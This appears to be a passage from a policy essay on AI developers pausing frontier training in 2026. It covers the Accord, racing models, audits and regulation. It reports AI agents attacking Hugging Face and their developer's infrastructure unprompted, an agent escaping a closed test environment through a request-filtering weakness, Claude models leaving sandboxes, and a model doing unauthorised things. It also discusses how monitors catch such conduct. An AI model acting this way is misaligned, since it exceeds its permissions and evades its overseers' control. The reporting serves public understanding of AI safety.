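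Competition soon tested the guidelines. By 1977 several groups were racing to copy the insulin gene in bacteria, which promised both fame and a valuable drug. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned about the uncertified carrier only months later, from a report in *Science*. The guidelines did not bind Genentech, a company founded in 1976, though it said it followed them. The moratorium shows that scientists competing for credit can stop together for seven months, but companies competing for a large market might not do the same.

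### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI had far more to lose by stopping than Berg did. In July 2026, it was testing its agents' hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately reduced when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which they had not been instructed to attack. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

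The company responded by halting research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then restarted them one at a time under tighter controls. On 7 August it announced a slower release for a new model, Astra, because of what it might be able to do in a cyberattack. Astra had played no part in the July break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier AI developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models for this reason.

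OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test whether the safeguards worked.

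OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It did estimate that automated monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When the monitors raised an alarm, staff were expected to stop the run if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found such reasoning to be an unreliable guide to a model's goals.

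No outsider could have made OpenAI keep this pause, because the company chose when it began, what it covered and when it ended. But the largest run was to resume when OpenAI had better evidence that its models were behaving as intended, whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's own safety framework, by contrast, has a clause that depends on what competitors do.

The pause was also limited. Product work and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, and outside researchers doubted that one developer slowing down would change much. Anthropic did not follow, telling reporters that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. Both companies were slowing some of their work, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that "neither is stopping".

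In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, and it was on sale by 11 September, at most five weeks after the company announced its delay.

### A second pause and a shelved model

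On 20 September an OpenAI agent found another way out of a test environment that was supposed to be closed. It was working on a task that involved looking up information. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it exploited a weakness in how the environment filtered requests for internet addresses and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

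OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its newest models. It said it would abandon the run in which the escape had happened and start a new one, even though the original run had already penalised such escapes. The pause applied only to internal work, so ChatGPT users noticed nothing. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition it would judge for itself. It resumed on 1 October.

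On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this useful trait against a tendency to do things nobody had authorised. OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns, and in this case they prevailed.

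These decisions depart from the sequence at two points. OpenAI gave safety work more computing power and time when it was under pressure from competitors, and it listened to staff who wanted to wait. It also proposed stricter rules for itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a training run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, though the company called that an "aspirational north star".

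OpenAI most likely acted because much of the danger fell on the company itself. Agents that attack their developer's computers threaten its secrets and research. The hazard externality was therefore smaller than for a danger that mostly affected strangers, and OpenAI would have had reason to act even if it cared only about itself. The evidence was also unusually clear because the failure had already happened, so executives did not have to weigh a 1% risk estimate from their safety staff.

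Heavy customer demand may have made the second pause easier. In September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company short of chips gives up less by halting training if it can use some of the freed chips to serve customers. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, and the August pause came before the shortage was reported, so the shortage is at most a small part of the explanation.

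Anthropic slowed some of its work too. After reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, it disclosed three in which Claude models got out of their test environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused training it considered non-essential. The slowdown looks like a response to its own accidents, and there is no sign that it was matching OpenAI.

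### Four rivals endorse a slower pace

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. Musk agreed with it within about an hour, Altman by 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that this was possibly "the day AI changed".

The only unilateral commitment here was Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, including office space, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei hoped that the leading developers would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping to coordinate them, but nobody promised to slow down without such an agreement.

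The endorsements required little sacrifice from the people who made them. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Giving up a share sale would normally be a convincing sign that a company meant to slow down, since one that planned to race would want the money. But by the end of the month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

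The four men had still said publicly that a slower pace would be better, which made it harder for any of them to claim later that the others would never cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such non-binding statements could matter when the level of danger is in the middle range.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

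1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text, they are "committed to doing this," and it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Each company's promises apply regardless of what its rivals do, but they concern procedures, and a company that ignored them would face no penalty.

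Reactions that day showed that the signatories and the government understood the document differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that the job was done. The same day, OpenAI presented new products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

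The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after meeting with the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still not receive its first audit report until two years after hiring the auditor.

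The dates are still an improvement, because outsiders can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas nobody could say when a promise without a date had been broken. Auditors' fees and a few dozen staff also cost very little for companies of this size, which is part of the reason six rivals could agree so quickly.

### Did progress slow down?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released around the start of September 2026, scored 169. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of that month.

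At the earlier rate, the best score would have risen by two or three points between those releases, but it rose by five. That is about twice as fast as the recent trend, in the two months after the heads of the leading developers called for a slower pace. The increase came from the company whose chief executive had made the original appeal.

This comparison uses only two models, and scores tend to rise in jumps. Much of the work on Fable 5.2 must have taken place before September, so a slowdown that began that month might not appear in releases until 2027. The index also can't measure what a developer has built but not released, or how much faster progress would have been without the pauses. Anthropic didn't break a promise, since Amodei had asked for limits that would apply to everyone. Still, these scores are evidence against the claim that pacing has already slowed the frontier.

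By 17 November, Epoch AI had found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model OpenAI had shelved, was roughly level with Fable 5.2. OpenAI was still in joint first place after two pauses, an abandoned training run and a cancelled release. It might have been ahead without them, but a developer evidently can stop for a couple of weeks at a time without losing the race. That undermines the claim that any pause is commercial suicide. But because OpenAI kept its position, these pauses are weak evidence of whether a developer would accept a delay that made it lose the lead.

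### What audits can do if speed is free

Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race because it does not change each company's reward for speed. Requiring the Accord's four layers by law would not change that reward either, since each company could still choose how fast to go.

Adding a voluntary promise about speed would not help much either. If the three developers in Gan's model all promised to go as slowly as they would under a common rule, each would gain by speeding up again and would know that the same was true of the others.

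Even so, audits can lower the risk. If they led every developer in the model to double the share of its compute used for safety research, from 5% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 68%. Audits might also make safety research more effective, for instance by showing researchers which safeguards fail. If the same research produced a quarter more safety knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if developers didn't speed up. But they would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, and the chance would settle at 66%, undoing about a quarter of the improvement.

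Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by seven or nine percentage points would be worth far more than any auditor's fee, even though a limit on speed could cut it much further. These figures have the same weakness as the rest of Gan's numbers, which come from an invented scenario. Gan also acknowledges that the model does not measure how well monitoring works. In September, the monitors OpenAI had expanded over the summer caught the escape within minutes, which is some evidence that monitoring can work quickly.

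How much the Accord's audits find will depend on details it leaves open. It does not require companies to publish the results, so rivals and the public may learn nothing from them. Each company also hires its own auditor, so auditors have the same reason as New York's garages to be lenient. Evaluators who worked inside every developer and could report on its progress would do more, because they could reveal secret racing.

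### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety:

- trust that the others will cooperate;
- large shared gains if everyone does;
- limited exposure, meaning a small loss for a developer that cooperates alone;
- limited advantage from racing while others hold back;
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

Suppose a developer values both it and its rival slowing down at 10, both racing at 0, slowing down alone at −6, and racing while its rival slows down at 8. If the rival slows down with probability p, the expected value of slowing down is 10p − 6(1 − p) and the expected value of racing is 8p, so slowing down is the better choice only if p is above 75%.

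If any one of the other four conditions improves by 4 points, the developer needs to be only 50% confident that its rival will slow down. For example, it could lose only 2 by slowing down alone, or gain only 4 by racing against a cautious rival. But if racing against a cautious rival were worth 12, more than the 10 it gets when both slow down, it would race even if it were certain that the rival would keep its word. More trust wouldn't change that unless the reward for racing fell below 10.

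The DNA moratorium did well on nearly every condition. The scientists knew one another and could expect to read about any forbidden experiment, a laboratory that waited lost only a few months, and an epidemic started by one of them would have harmed them all. OpenAI's pauses did well mainly in limiting exposure, because they were short. They needed no trust, since the company expected nothing from its rivals. The Accord may well last because it requires so little that a company loses almost nothing by complying alone, but such small requirements also change little.

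A long slowdown among the leading AI developers is harder on each count. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading developers are close together, because a small breach can then decide who leads. In November the top two were practically tied. They also warn that a developer that thinks the danger is low sees less harm in breaking an agreement, so developers who are more worried have less reason to trust it.

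### When someone else can punish cheating

Industry self-regulation may work better when an outside body can enforce it. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. American chemical companies run a similar programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear programme has the better reputation, and suggest that this may be because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

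Other explanations are possible. Most electricity companies in 1979 had a protected local market, so they couldn't take each other's customers by running their reactors carelessly. They also knew that a second serious accident anywhere might close every plant in the country. AI developers may face a similar shared risk, but they don't have protected markets, so an outside enforcer is more important for them.

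The American government has mostly asked for cooperation so far. An executive order in June 2026 requested access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Commerce Department's order suspending Fable 5 that month showed that officials can stop a model, but developers cannot plan around a single intervention as they could around a rule.

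State laws are more predictable. California already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

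These laws help with trust, because a company that has to report accidents can't easily pretend to be safer than it is. They also limit exposure, since a developer that pays for an audit knows that its main American rivals must pay for one too. They do almost nothing about the advantage from racing, because none of them limits how fast developers can move, and a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of OpenAI's reported valuation.

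They may also miss some of the riskiest work. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the European Union's AI Act. The framework applies to models the company has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

### Antitrust law and China

A binding agreement on speed would do the most to reduce the advantage of cheating, but antitrust lawyers are also most likely to question this kind of agreement. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, although they deal only with safety controls. The Justice Department judges many joint research and standard-setting projects under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of banning them outright. Gan thinks a limit on research could justifiably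 be treated differently from an agreement on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Antitrust law gives companies a better excuse for not agreeing on how fast to develop AI than for not working on safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before acting. The company's own pauses showed that it could act without either. A government could also remove the antitrust obstacle by limiting the speed of development, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another.

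But an American law would not bind China. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals, and that if they slowed down more, Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead were nine months, for instance, American developers could delay by nine months in total without falling behind, however dangerous their models turned out to be.

Amodei would like to create more room to slow down by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In terms of the five conditions, a wider lead limits America's exposure but may damage trust, because Chinese officials have little reason to believe that a country trying to cut off their chip supply wants to slow down for everyone's sake.

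For that reason, Amodei begins with agreements that would need less trust. He thinks the most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models against a common standard before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to treaties that capped nuclear missiles but left each side able to deter the other. A speed limit would be harder to verify than those treaties, however, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot tell whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

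### Whom would common rules protect?

Late on 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to get rules that keep out competitors.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over billions of dollars in sales, while a new one cannot. A speed limit could protect the leaders even more directly. As Gan observes, when everyone complies equally, nobody's position in the race changes, so whoever was ahead when the limit began would stay ahead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass people, acknowledges that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent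 a concentration of power".

Sacks's test is less fair than it sounds, because a developer can prove its sincerity only by accepting all the disadvantages of cooperating alone. The models of racing show why a developer that truly feared a catastrophe might still refuse. OpenAI also passed a version of the test later that month, when it stopped training its newest models even though no law required it to.

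The laws that companies ask for are better evidence. A company that wanted protection would probably seek a single national law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded anyone who complied from lawsuits. In his second essay, Amodei asked for nearly the opposite: federal rules that states can exceed in most areas, and that don't protect a company that obeys them from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. New York's revenue threshold also answers part of the objection, since a start-up would not have to comply until it was a large business.

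None of this rules out self-interest, and Anthropic could gain from a speed limit whatever its motives, though how much would depend on the limit's design. If the law capped how fast each company could improve its models, it would preserve the leaders' advantage while it lasted. If it stopped any company from exceeding a given level of capability until the company had shown it could do so safely, the leaders would have to wait at that level while their competitors caught up.
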